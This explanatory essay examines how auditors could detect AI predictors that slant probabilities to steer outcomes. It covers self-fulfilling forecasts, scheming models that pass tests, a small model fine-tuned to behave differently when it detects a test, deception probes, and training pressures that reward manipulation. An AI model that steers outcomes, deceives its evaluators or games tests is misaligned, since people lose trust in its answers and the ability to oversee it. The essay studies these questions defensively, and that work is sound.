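# Interpretability evidence that an AI predictor is not planning around the consequences of its answers

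## Why a predictor's accuracy does not reveal its motives

An AI predictor takes a statement about the world, returns the probability that it is true, and does nothing else. LawZero, an AI safety research organisation, introduces one such design in *The Case for Scientist AI*. In its example, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. Part of the appeal is safety, because a system that only estimates probabilities seems to have less room to do harm than an agent, which pursues goals by acting in the world.

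People act on a predictor's probabilities, so its answers change the world it describes. A neural network could in principle have learned to give some answers because of what they will cause, rather than because they are its best estimates. This behaviour is called outcome-steering. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, might offer a way to check for it, though the hard part is showing that it is absent.

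Suppose a laboratory has designed a safety monitor that halts an AI agent when its actions depart from its instructions. A full trial would take months and a lot of computing, so the laboratory first gives a predictor this statement: "In a six-month trial, the monitor will cut unauthorised actions by at least half." The predictor assigns it a probability of 0.2, and the laboratory spends its money on something else.

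Systems that do part of this job already exist. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of past research ideas and gave it a tool for retrieving papers. On 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, it correctly picked which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. On 45 pairs from language-model research, with alignment among the topics, it scored 64.4%, against 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts per pair. That gap is seven pairs, so the margin over the experts is less certain than the 77% figure. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, reached 77.1% on a different test set with a much smaller model; GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the same set. Both systems choose between two ideas rather than assign a probability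 to a statement, and neither paper reports any outcome-steering. But Mule and colleagues propose using their system to shortlist ideas before anyone runs an experiment, which is almost exactly the laboratory's situation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a higher-stakes use for a non-agentic predictor, as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. A small shift in the estimate can then decide whether the action goes ahead.

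### How people respond to AI predictions

In the laboratory's case the influence is obvious, because it asked in order to decide what to fund. There is also experimental evidence that people change their behaviour merely because they believe an AI has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four preregistered online studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox from decision theory. Box A held a guaranteed $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take Box B alone, and nothing if it had predicted both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, and they did not see the prediction before choosing. Taking both boxes therefore pays a dollar more than taking Box B alone, whatever Box B contains.

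In Study 1, 41 of 100 participants took Box B alone, giving up a sure dollar, when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had set the contents. The gap was wider in Study 2 (N = 601), where 45.0% did so with an AI predictor, 42.0% when they had first chatted with the AI, and 15.3% with a random generator. Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimated that AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Study 3 (N = 303) used hypothetical decisions about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and freelance work. Participants followed the same pattern in 26.7% of choices with an AI prediction and 10.6% with no prediction. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect, at 36.6%, so the effect is not specific to AI.

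Study 4 (N = 201) repeated the choice over five rounds and showed participants the prediction and the result after each one. For about half of them the AI always predicted "Box B alone", and for the rest it always predicted "both". In the "both" group, the share taking Box B alone fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last, compared with 15.3% in Study 2 with a random generator. Study 4 had no random control group, so this comparison is between studies. The AI's overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado read the rise as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. Some of it probably has a simpler explanation. Box B was empty every time in the "both" group, so participants who noticed had an ordinary reason to take the dollar as well. Under either explanation, the AI's accuracy improved because people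 adapted to it.

The "AI" in these experiments gave preset answers rather than real forecasts, and the stakes were a few dollars. The experiments do not measure how closely a research laboratory would follow a published probability, and a predictor with a proven record might well have more influence than a label on a screen.

### Two predictors with one record

An evaluator can judge a predictor by scoring its probabilities on questions whose answers are now known. An honest predictor always returns its best estimate. An outcome-steering predictor does the same until a misleading answer would bring about something it is disposed to favour, so up to that question the two predictors have the same record.

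Even afterwards the difference is tiny. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the statement proved true, 0 if false), averaged over all questions. Say the outcome-steering predictor answers 9,999 questions honestly and then returns 0.2 for the monitor when its best estimate is 0.6. If 0.6 is the right probability, the false answer is expected to add (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 to the score for that question, which worsens the average over 10,000 questions by 0.000016. If the trial goes ahead and the monitor works, that result was only three times as likely under 0.6 as under 0.2, and an honest predictor that made a mistake would have the same record. More likely there is no trial, because the answer was 0.2. When people use a predictor for shortlisting, they test fewer of the options it scores low, so they collect less evidence that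 could show those scores were wrong.

A predictor can also be accurate because it steers outcomes to match its predictions. LawZero gives the example of a World Cup footballer for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. His forecast is correct, but it is very little evidence of his skill as a forecaster. A predictor whose published answers influence events has a similar but weaker opportunity to make its predictions come true.

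Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether advanced AIs might perform well in training in order to gain power later, and called such systems schemers. A schemer would pass tests designed to reveal its motives, so passing them does little to rule out scheming, especially when the evaluator can observe only behaviour. This problem also applies to predictors. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and was trained by standard methods, but that estimate does not carry over to a predictor trained only to match a fixed set of data, because it is a different kind of system.

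Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a theorem with three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour on a finite set of interactions.
- The possible aims include some under which behaviour depends on cues correlated with being tested.
- Two different aims produce the same behaviour on every tested interaction and different behaviour somewhere else.

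Under these assumptions, no test based on behaviour alone can distinguish the two aims. The probability of any test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's moves and the system's responses. If the responses have the same probabilities under both aims, so does every transcript and every score computed from the transcripts.

A sceptic could fairly object that the third assumption nearly contains the conclusion. The result is only as interesting as that assumption is realistic. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised training to fine-tune Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, so that it complied when the prompt explicitly marked a test and diverged when the prompt conveyed the same thing less directly. This shows that such a model can exist, but not how often normal training would produce one.

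The same paper gives a bound that points to a partial remedy. Let R stand for the regime (test or real use), Z for what the system can observe, and I(Z; R) for the information that Z carries about R. Then the distance V between the system's behaviour in the two regimes satisfies

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)).

V is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two regimes can give to any set of outputs. If the inputs carry no information about whether a test is under way, behaviour cannot differ between testing and use, so an evaluator should make tests look like real use. But even 0.02 nats of information (about 0.03 bits) permits a difference of 0.2. For a predictor, the question itself can carry this information, because a question about an unreleased safety method does not look much like one from an archive of settled forecasts.

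A bad answer in deployment does not identify a predictor's motive either. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents crossing a grid that contains lava. Visible guardrails flank the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but appear only half the time in deployment. One agent navigates by the guardrails and makes mistakes when they are missing. Another tries to minimise its steps, keeping to the safe path where guardrails are dense and taking a risky shortcut elsewhere. Both pass the tests and then go wrong in deployment, the first because its navigation is fragile and the second because of its aim.

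### Looking inside the network

The honest predictor and the outcome-steering predictor would answer some question differently, so their networks must perform different computations, even if no test so far has exposed the difference. This is the basic reason for an auditor to supplement black-box methods, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, with white-box methods, which read or change its internals. Santos-Grueiro agrees that separating the hypotheses would take white-box evidence, but considers it an open problem to tell whether a given internal feature reflects a robust aim or a superficial habit.

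Asking the predictor to explain itself takes less work, but the explanation is just another output, and a predictor that steers outcomes could give a good one. Asking for reasoning can also reduce accuracy. When Wen and colleagues trained their model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy dropped from 77.0% to about 48%. Mule and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 77.1% to 71.35%. In both cases, the most accurate version gave only a verdict.

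Careful training might make a predictor less likely to plan around the consequences of its answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training under "consequence-invariance", which among other things forbids rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. They are still concerned that the network's weights could hide a goal-pursuing process that gives coherent explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety.

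A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer until it produces an output. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers it computes while processing a particular input are its **activations**. A **representation** is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something. For example, if questions about AI safety shift the activations in one direction and questions about football shift them in another, the network represents the topic.

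A **probe** is a small classifier that detects one such property. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many labelled examples, records the activations h from a chosen layer, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) is near 1 for examples with the property and near 0 for the rest. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researcher then tests the probe on examples it has not seen. For outcome-steering, researchers have no ready supply of confirmed cases to use as labelled examples. This is one reason they build planted test models, which are trained to have a known hidden behaviour.

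The usual measure of a probe's performance is its **AUROC**, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose a deception probe scores three deceptive answers 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three honest answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The deceptive answer has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But an auditor who flags every answer scoring above 0.5 will miss one of the three deceptive answers and wrongly flag one of the three honest ones. AUROC measures ranking, so it doesn't determine where to set the threshold or how much harm each kind of error would do.

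A probe can find information that the network never uses, because activations carry much about the input that has no bearing on the output, and a probe will pick up whatever separates its training examples. Researchers test whether the network uses a piece of information with an **activation intervention**, in which they change the activations in the middle of a run and see whether the output changes. They might add a vector along the direction that the probe found, or copy in activations from a run on a different input. If the auditor alters the representation of "the laboratory will abandon the monitor" and the predictor's answer moves from 0.2 to 0.5, that representation probably has some causal influence on the answer. However, a large change can push the network into a state that no real input would produce, and an unchanged output does not prove that the information is unused, since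 the network may also carry it by another route.

Finding a representation in a network doesn't show how the network uses it, which is a particular problem when studying a predictor. Bengio and colleagues want an honest predictor to be able to forecast the effects of its own published answers, which presumably requires representing those effects somewhere. Finding them inside the network therefore doesn't prove that the predictor is steering outcomes.

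In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues observed that interpretability may detect deceptive behaviour but "does not certify a lack thereof", and said the same of current tests of AI capabilities. They also warned that developers who screen for deception without removing the traits that cause it may end up selecting the systems that hide it best.

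## Stating the claim: forecasting consequences versus choosing answers by them

Before an auditor looks for outcome-steering inside a network, they need to decide what would count as finding it. "The predictor takes account of the effects of its answers" is too loose, because it covers three different properties:

- Representing effects: the network's activations carry the information that people will read the answer and may act on it.
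- Forecasting effects: for a candidate answer, the predictor can estimate what would follow from publishing it.
- Choosing by effects: the predictor gives one answer rather than another because of what would follow.

A predictor is outcome-steering only if it chooses its answers by their effects. In the case of the safety monitor, the predictor might represent that a funding committee will read its answer, and forecast that the committee will drop the monitor if the answer is 0.2. If its best estimate is 0.6 and it returns 0.6, that is unobjectionable. It is steering if it instead returns 0.2 because the committee will then drop the monitor.

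A predictor that knew nothing about its own influence would be easier to audit. But Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of LawZero's design, that a predictor that ignores the effects of its own estimates risks systematic error, while one that takes them into account may have an incentive to pick answers that bring about the world they describe.

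### A bank that fails when people expect it to

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the estimate is below 20%, depositors stay calm and the bank fails 5% of the time. If it is 20% or higher, so many people withdraw their money that the bank fails 98% of the time.

A predictor with no concept of its own influence might estimate from the bank's accounts that the bank has a 25% chance of failing. The newspaper prints the estimate, depositors panic, and the true probability rises to 98%. The error came from leaving out the effect of publication, so better data about the accounts would not have helped.

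Write f(p) for the probability of failure once the newspaper has published p. An answer is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning that it is correct given that it was published. Here 5% and 98% both qualify, and no other answer does. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2026 paper, write the condition as

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor, y the statement, x the context, and "do" marks an intervention that sets the published answer to q. The released probability must be one that the predictor would still give after allowing for the effect of releasing it.

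Some questions have no self-consistent answer. If publishing a figure below 20% made the bank's managers complacent, so that the risk of failure became 60%, and publishing a higher figure brought in a regulator who cut the risk to 5%, every published number would be wrong. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues would release an answer that comes as close as possible to satisfying the condition.

In the original example there are two correct answers, and an accuracy score does not treat them equally. If the predictor publishes p and the bank then fails with probability p, the Brier score is (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p. Its expected value is

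p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The expected score is 0.0475 for 5% and 0.0196 for 98%. Lower is better, so a predictor that picks the answer with the best expected score publishes 98%, and the bank almost certainly fails. The predictor does this without any interest in banks, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues more generally that scoring such systems on accuracy rewards them for using their answers to make the world more predictable, and warns that this can be dangerous even if the result is not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

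### Good scores and honest answers

The best-scoring answer in the bank example is at least self-consistent, but that is an accident of the sharp threshold at 20%. Real depositors would probably respond more gradually. The expected Brier score of any answer p is

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²,

and its slope is 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) measures how much a small change in the answer changes the probability of failure. At a self-consistent answer the first term is zero. The second is zero only if the answer is exactly one half or if small changes in it have no effect on depositors. Otherwise the predictor can improve its expected score by shading its answer slightly away from the truth.

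Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove a much more general result in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Under strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, honesty gives the best expected score as long as answers don't influence events. But for every such rule, there are situations with a single self-consistent answer in which some other answer scores better. If the response to predictions varies smoothly and at random, then under mild conditions the best-scoring answer is almost never self-consistent, setting aside answers that put a probability at exactly 0 or 1.

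They also have a bank example, with a smoother response:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent answers are 10%, 60% and 90%, with expected Brier scores of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But a predictor that announces a bank run as certain does better than any of them, because the run then happens with probability 94.6% and the expected score is 0.054. The predictor that maximises accuracy therefore overstates the risk by 5.4 percentage points and also brings about the run.

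In simulations with simple linear responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors above 5 to 10% were common. For questions with two possible outcomes and a known limit on how strongly predictions affect events, they could design scoring rules that make the gap between the answer and the truth as small as desired. However, these rules must reward accuracy exponentially more in some parts of the probability range than in others, and one self-consistent answer still scores higher than another. For three or more outcomes, they prove that no proper scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small.

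These results assume a predictor that knows how people will respond to its answers and chooses answers to maximise its expected score through that response. They show what such a predictor would say, but not whether training would produce one. That depends on what the training rewards.

A predictor can also reach a self-consistent answer without choosing it for its effects. Suppose it starts with a provisional answer, works out the probability of failure if the newspaper published that answer, adopts the result as its new answer, and repeats. At each step it treats the probability of failure as given and tries to match it. If it starts from 10%, it moves to 5% and stays there, but if it starts from 30%, it moves to 98% and stays there. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss several procedures of this kind and note that the final answer depends on accidents such as the starting point, rather than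 on which answer would score best.

A published 98% could come from a predictor that chose it because it would score well, or from one that reached it after happening to start at 30%. Both predictors are well calibrated and differ only in the computation behind the answer, so an auditor can't tell them apart by their answers or calibration.

### When effects may influence an answer

The bank example also shows that "forecast effects influence the answer" is too broad a definition of outcome-steering. To give a self-consistent answer, any predictor must use its forecast of what depositors will do. That forecast is evidence about whether the bank will fail, which is what the newspaper asked.

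An honest predictor may use the effects of its answer as evidence, but not as grounds for preferring one answer to another. If publishing p would change the probability of the statement, the predictor must allow for that change. It may not favour 98% because failure is easier to predict, or 5% because it is disposed to keep banks open. Choosing 5% for that reason is still steering, even if the outcome is good, and an auditor who excused it would have to trust the network's idea of what is good.

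The evidence supports both 5% and 98%, so something has to choose between them. LawZero takes that choice away from the network. During training, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, the predictor answers only conditional questions of the form "If you were to output q, how probable would the event be?" They consider it an open problem to ensure that these answers are accurate. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, ordinary program code around the predictor, called the scaffold, then selects a self-consistent answer by explicit, audited criteria, and may prefer the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores which outcome is better and picks the answer that commits to the least about the future.

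Both rules would probably choose 5% for the bank. The second isn't perfectly neutral, because over many questions it would tend to favour less predictable futures. But anyone can read it and object to it, which makes it better than a preference hidden in the predictor's weights.

### LawZero's formal condition

Bengio and colleagues try to define precisely what it means for a predictor not to choose its answers by their consequences. Their condition, consequence-invariance, involves shuffling possible futures and checking whether the predictor's answers change accordingly.

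Let a world ω be a complete description of how everything turns out, past and future. The past, in their sense, contains the training data and everything that might have caused it. The prior P₀ gives the probability of each event before the predictor has seen any data. A permitted shuffle σ is a reversible rule that sends every world to another world, subject to two conditions:

- σ(ω) has the same past as ω, for every world ω.
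- P₀(σE) = P₀(E), for every event E, where σE is the event that E becomes after the shuffle.

Call the set of all permitted shuffles C. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every σ in C and every question it can take, with y the statement and x the context as before. Put simply, if neither the past nor the prior can tell two futures apart, the predictor must treat them alike. For a fair coin that someone will toss next year, one permitted shuffle swaps heads and tails. The predictor must then give both the same probability, even if a great deal depends on the toss.

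The ideal predictor in LawZero's design, which updates the prior on the training data exactly as probability theory requires, satisfies the condition. The proof is short. A shuffle leaves the data D unchanged and preserves the prior, so

P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D),

and these are the ideal predictor's answers after and before the shuffle.

A predictor that answers 0.5 to everything also satisfies the condition, so satisfying it doesn't guarantee accuracy. A predictor can also violate the condition by mistake. If imperfect training leads the network to assign 0.52 to next year's coin flip, it breaks the symmetry without any motive. Bengio and colleagues expect nearly every untrained network to violate the condition, so they require the training process to be invariant rather than the network at every moment.

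### Steering with perfect calibration

Their best illustration is a random walk. A marker sits on a line of whole numbers and moves one place up or down at each step. Before each step, the predictor publishes a probability that the marker will go up. The marker then goes up with that probability, except that the true probability never drops below 1/4 or rises above 3/4. Any published probability from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-consistent.

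Suppose a predictor says 3/4 whenever the marker is below 3, 1/4 whenever it is above 3, and 1/2 at 3. It is perfectly calibrated. About three-quarters of the steps to which it assigns 3/4 go up, for example, and no scoring of stated probabilities against observed frequencies could find a fault. Yet the marker drifts towards 3 from both sides, and in the long run it spends about 78% of its time at 3 or one place away. If the predictor had always said 1/2, the marker would have wandered freely, and after 10,000 steps it would typically be about 100 places from its starting point.

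Consequence-invariance rules this predictor out. Consider a shuffle that reflects the line around 0, so that up becomes down, position 5 becomes position −5, and a published probability q becomes 1 − q. Bengio and colleagues assume that the prior treats all published answers as equally likely, which makes this a permitted shuffle. An invariant predictor must then satisfy

Q(up | z) = Q(down | −z) = 1 − Q(up | −z)

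at every position z. If b(z) is the predictor's bias, Q(up | z) − 1/2, this means that b(−z) = −b(z). Any upward push on one side must have an equal downward push at the mirror position, and at 0 there can be no push at all. The predictor that holds the marker near 3 fails:

| Position z | Bias at z | Bias at −z | Mirror symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1/4 | +1/4 | holds |
| 3 | 0 | +1/4 | broken |
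| 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 | broken |
| 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 | broken |

The violation appears only at positions from −3 to 3. Further out, the predictor pushes the marker inward from both sides with equal strength, which the symmetry allows. An auditor who tested only distant positions would find nothing wrong, even though the predictor was steering the marker there too.

Bengio and colleagues state two limits of the example. The condition gives no protection against a target that the shuffle leaves in place. If the target were 0 instead of 3, the predictor would still meet the condition, because pushing the marker towards 0 from both sides is symmetric. The protection also depends on how many permitted shuffles map the event in question to a clearly different event that the predictor can be asked about. They call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

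More symmetry gives more protection. In a second version of the walk, the line is a circle and a random offset moves the marker after deployment. All positions on the circle are then equivalent, so an invariant predictor cannot drive the marker to any particular place.

It's much less clear what the shuffle would be for a bank or a safety monitor. Swapping "the bank fails" with "the bank survives" would turn an answer of 5% into 95%, and 95% is not self-consistent in the newspaper example. A real bank's failure and survival also differ in countless ways for employees, borrowers and other banks. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted shuffle generally has to preserve the logic of the entire world, and they present the condition as a specification, not as a practical black-box test. To show a violation, an auditor would need a shuffle that moves the relevant event, and nobody has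 one for most questions that people want answered.

### Two older criteria

Earlier work on predictive AI applied the condition to the computation rather than to the pattern of answers. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguished two kinds of consequences that each step of a program has. Some are internal to the algorithm, and would be the same if the program ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker. Others pass through the outside world. Every step has some outside effects, if only by warming the chip, so Byrnes's criterion is that no step happens because of its anticipated effects in the real world. He compared this to a butterfly whose wingbeat contributes to a distant tornado, where the tornado does not help explain why the butterfly flapped its wings.

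The criterion fits the distinction between forecasting and choosing fairly well. It allows a predictor to model people who manipulate others, to forecast the effects of its own answers, and to search through several ways of producing an estimate and keep the best. It also applies to what happens inside the network, so it can distinguish between two predictors that give identical answers.

The criterion's weak point is the word "because". One objection raised in discussion was that a network may contain a step simply because it was the easiest way to fit the training data. That explanation involves no real-world effects, yet the step itself might consist of planning to bring some about. Byrnes replied that both kinds of explanation can be true, one for how the step got there and one for what it does. That seems right, but an auditor still needs to explain what the step does, possibly in a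 network with billions of weights, and the criterion doesn't include a method for doing so.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, wanted a property that was easier to check. *Open Problems in Myopia*, which Hubinger co-wrote, describes agents that give no weight to anything after the present step, and so would never do their current task badly to make a later one easier. Hubinger proposed that overseers use interpretability tools to verify myopia during training, instead of searching for deception directly, because a network that is already deceptive may work to defeat the search. A check for myopia would need to be reliable only on networks that are not yet deceptive, provided that myopia excludes deception and that training cannot turn a myopic network into a deceptive one without passing through a stage the overseer would reject.

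This is an attractive way to avoid a contest with the network, but a predictor that is indifferent to later steps can still steer outcomes. The predictor that publishes 98% for the bank can be perfectly myopic in this sense, since it chooses its answer only for the score on the present question, and the answer that scores best is the one that ruins the bank. To exclude that case, the condition would have to cover the effects of the current answer as well as the prospects for later ones. Fornasiere and colleagues use the word in a related way, requiring a "myopic" training signal that rewards only accuracy on the given query. They pair it with the conditional questions described above, which are meant to remove the reward for choosing between futures.

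Myopia doesn't limit how far an answer's effects extend, either. *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI*, which concerns AI built with roughly today's methods, includes a dispute about this. One side argued that an AI able to design a useful nanosystem must produce a design with good consequences far in the future, and that calling its inner workings myopic changes nothing. The other side replied that this misunderstood what myopia meant. A predictor's forecast about a new drug may affect medicine for decades without those effects having influenced which forecast it selected. An auditor checking for outcome-steering examines how the forecast was selected. The drug's consequences still matter to whoever decides how to use the forecast, but they need a different kind of assessment.

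### The claim to write down

None of these criteria can be handed to an auditor unchanged. Consequence-invariance is exact but hard to apply to ordinary questions, Byrnes's criterion has the right subject but no test, and myopia lets the bank case through. A workable claim can borrow from all of them if it is narrow enough. For the laboratory, it might read:

This claim covers the predictor with its current weights and no memory between questions. It applies to questions about whether a proposed AI safety method will meet a stated target, whether they come from laboratory staff, outside reviewers or automated tests. The effects of publishing an answer influence the predictor's choice only by changing how likely the method is to meet the target. The predictor does not favour an answer because it would affect which methods receive funding, whether anyone retrains or replaces the predictor,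 or how predictable this or any later outcome becomes.

A claim about the model should specify whether it covers the network alone or a larger system that uses it. LawZero's predictor can answer directly, or it can average its estimates over explanatory statements proposed by a second model, and a claim about the network alone does not cover that combination. The scaffold in Bengio and colleagues' design includes a guardrail that withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount. The guardrail deliberately makes the system sensitive to consequences. An auditor who looked only at the released answers would find that they depend on their effects, and could wrongly attribute this to the network.

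The "no memory between questions" condition also makes plans that need many coordinated answers harder to carry out, because the predictor has to reconstruct the plan from each question separately. Such plans are still possible, since a network can apply the same fixed policy every time.

The claim specifies which questions and readers it covers because a predictor could behave differently across them. If a predictor gave its best estimates on football matches but slanted its answers on AI safety, the claim would be true of football but not of all questions. Similarly, if it answered automated tests honestly but the funding committee strategically, the claim would hold only if it were limited to the tests. An auditor who has examined only some of these cases should limit the claim to them.

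Effects are the hardest part to specify. An auditor can't check for sensitivity to every possible effect, so the list should start with the ones that matter most to the people relying on the answers. Funding is an easy effect to check, because the monitor's performance in a six-month trial does not depend on why the laboratory decided to run it. The best estimate should therefore be the same whether the committee will use it to allocate money or just file it away, as long as nothing else about the trial changes. This simple comparison doesn't work for the bank, because publishing the figure changes the risk.

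Predictability has to be listed separately. A predictor that steers events only to improve its accuracy would publish 98% for the bank regardless of who owned it or what happened to its depositors. An auditor who varied only those facts would see the same answer each time and wrongly conclude that the predictor was not choosing answers by their consequences.

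## What the training process says before anyone looks inside

Every tool for examining a network's internals can miss what it is meant to detect, so a clean result lowers the probability of outcome-steering but doesn't bring it to zero. The probability that remains depends partly on how likely outcome-steering was before the examination. Suppose two laboratories run the same probes on their predictors and find nothing. The first trained its predictor on an archive of settled questions, and the second used months of ratings from people who read its forecasts. The second laboratory should remain more worried, because its training could have rewarded outcome-steering directly.

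The main source for this starting probability is the training record, which consists of the code that computes the objective and the updates, the data, and the log of which versions the developers kept and why. The record can show whether anything in training rewarded steering, and an auditor can read it without any interpretability work. The auditor still has to judge what probability the record supports.

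### Feedback from deployed answers

An auditor should first check whether the effects of deployed answers influenced training. Bengio and colleagues require that the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing checkpoints (saved versions of the network) contain no signal that favours a predictor because of what its answers cause. This requirement covers consequences that the developers observed, predicted or merely wanted.

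Choosing between checkpoints is an easily overlooked way to favor a predictor that influences outcomes. Suppose a developer lends one checkpoint to each of two newspapers, both covering many banks like the one in the earlier example, and after a year keeps the checkpoint with the better Brier score. One publishes a 5% chance of failure for such banks and the other publishes 98%. Both are well calibrated, but 98% earns the better expected score, so the developer will probably keep the checkpoint that causes bank runs, even though no gradient rewarded it for causing them and nobody at the company wanted a bank to fail. Bengio and colleagues would let the developer compare checkpoints only on metrics computed from the fixed training data.

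*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this kind of selection in very small learners. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, but its "unit test" is still a clear illustration. The learner has no inputs and predicts two numbers at each step. Both come from bell curves centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step, so it is perfectly predictable.

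The loss is the squared error. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now, and removes the other number's variance, σ², from the loss at the next step. Over many steps, this lowers the total loss whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. A learner that does this fails the test, because it has made the task easier instead of predicting better.

Ordinary gradient descent almost never failed, because each update responds only to the error at the current step. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often failed, even though the loss function was the same. Failures were more common when the copying happened more often.

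A similar effect appeared in a simulated news recommender, where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic and affected whether they came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed users faster. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training produced less change than ordinary training.

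To fix this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through different copies of the environment, so that when one learner made its environment more predictable, a competitor got the benefit. This reduced failures in the unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it did not work well in the recommender. The unit-test learners had only one or two parameters, so their failure rates don't carry over to a modern predictor. Still, the results show why an auditor should ask about automated tuning as well as the loss function. This particular risk disappears if all the scores used for tuning come from a fixed archive, because predictions can't change answers that have already been recorded.

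Byrnes has argued that the method of calculating updates matters too. A network could in principle corrupt its own score through a hardware fault, for example by accessing memory in a pattern that flips nearby bits. Trial-and-error training would keep and refine this behavior, since it reinforces whatever improves the recorded score. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, differentiates only the operations the programmers wrote down, so it would not systematically strengthen the behavior even if it occurred by chance.

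The market can also select predictors after training has finished. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists economic competition among the pressures that could produce steering without anyone training for it. Customers who buy whichever predictor has the best record on live questions may do what the newspaper developer did with its checkpoints, and an auditor won't find that selection in the training code.

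### Approval as a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to earn more reward. If graders rate forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, the reward depends on how each forecast affects the grader, so a predictor could earn high ratings by giving a funding committee the figure its members hoped to see. A reward based on the Brier score for settled questions doesn't depend on anyone's reaction to the forecast.

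The auditor should also run this check on any model that the developers started from. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that language models acquire unintended goals in two stages. They first learn to imitate text by people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then pushes them towards behaving as coherent agents. The paper's evidence comes from other groups' experiments on AI agents, which are at best indirect evidence about predictors, but the argument is still a reason to examine the whole training history. Wen and colleagues built their research predictor on GPT-4.1, so their own fine-tuning data would cover only the last part of that history.

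Bengio and colleagues would not start from a pretrained language model, and they would label the training data so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. If a paper reports that a safety monitor works, the dataset records that its authors made this claim, along with when and where they published it. Whether the monitor works is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability. This seems particularly useful for forecasting research, where much of the text comes from people seeking funding. But Bengio and colleagues give only requirements for the labelling, not a completed algorithm, so an auditor would have to check how well a real system did it.

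### Earlier answers in later data

A predictor can learn from its predecessor to steer outcomes, even if its own objective is faultless. Suppose the newspaper's predictor has published 98% for hundreds of banks, and nearly all of them failed. A developer trains a new predictor on the banks' accounts and whether they failed, leaving out the published figures. The new predictor will learn that banks with such accounts nearly always fail, so it will publish something close to 98%, and the bank runs will continue.

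The safety laboratory's archive would have gaps instead, since it ran no trials of the monitors that received low probabilities.

Under Bengio and colleagues' proposal, the dataset for a later training run can still include outcomes that an earlier predictor influenced, which count as ordinary observations. They also want the predictor to learn what follows from publishing a given answer, and suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect events and adding the results to the data. The predictor can learn this from archived data only if the published answers are recorded alongside the outcomes. The auditor therefore needs to know which outcomes earlier answers could have affected, and whether the data include those answers.

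When a system learns continuously from its own behaviour, the problem can arise within a single run. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

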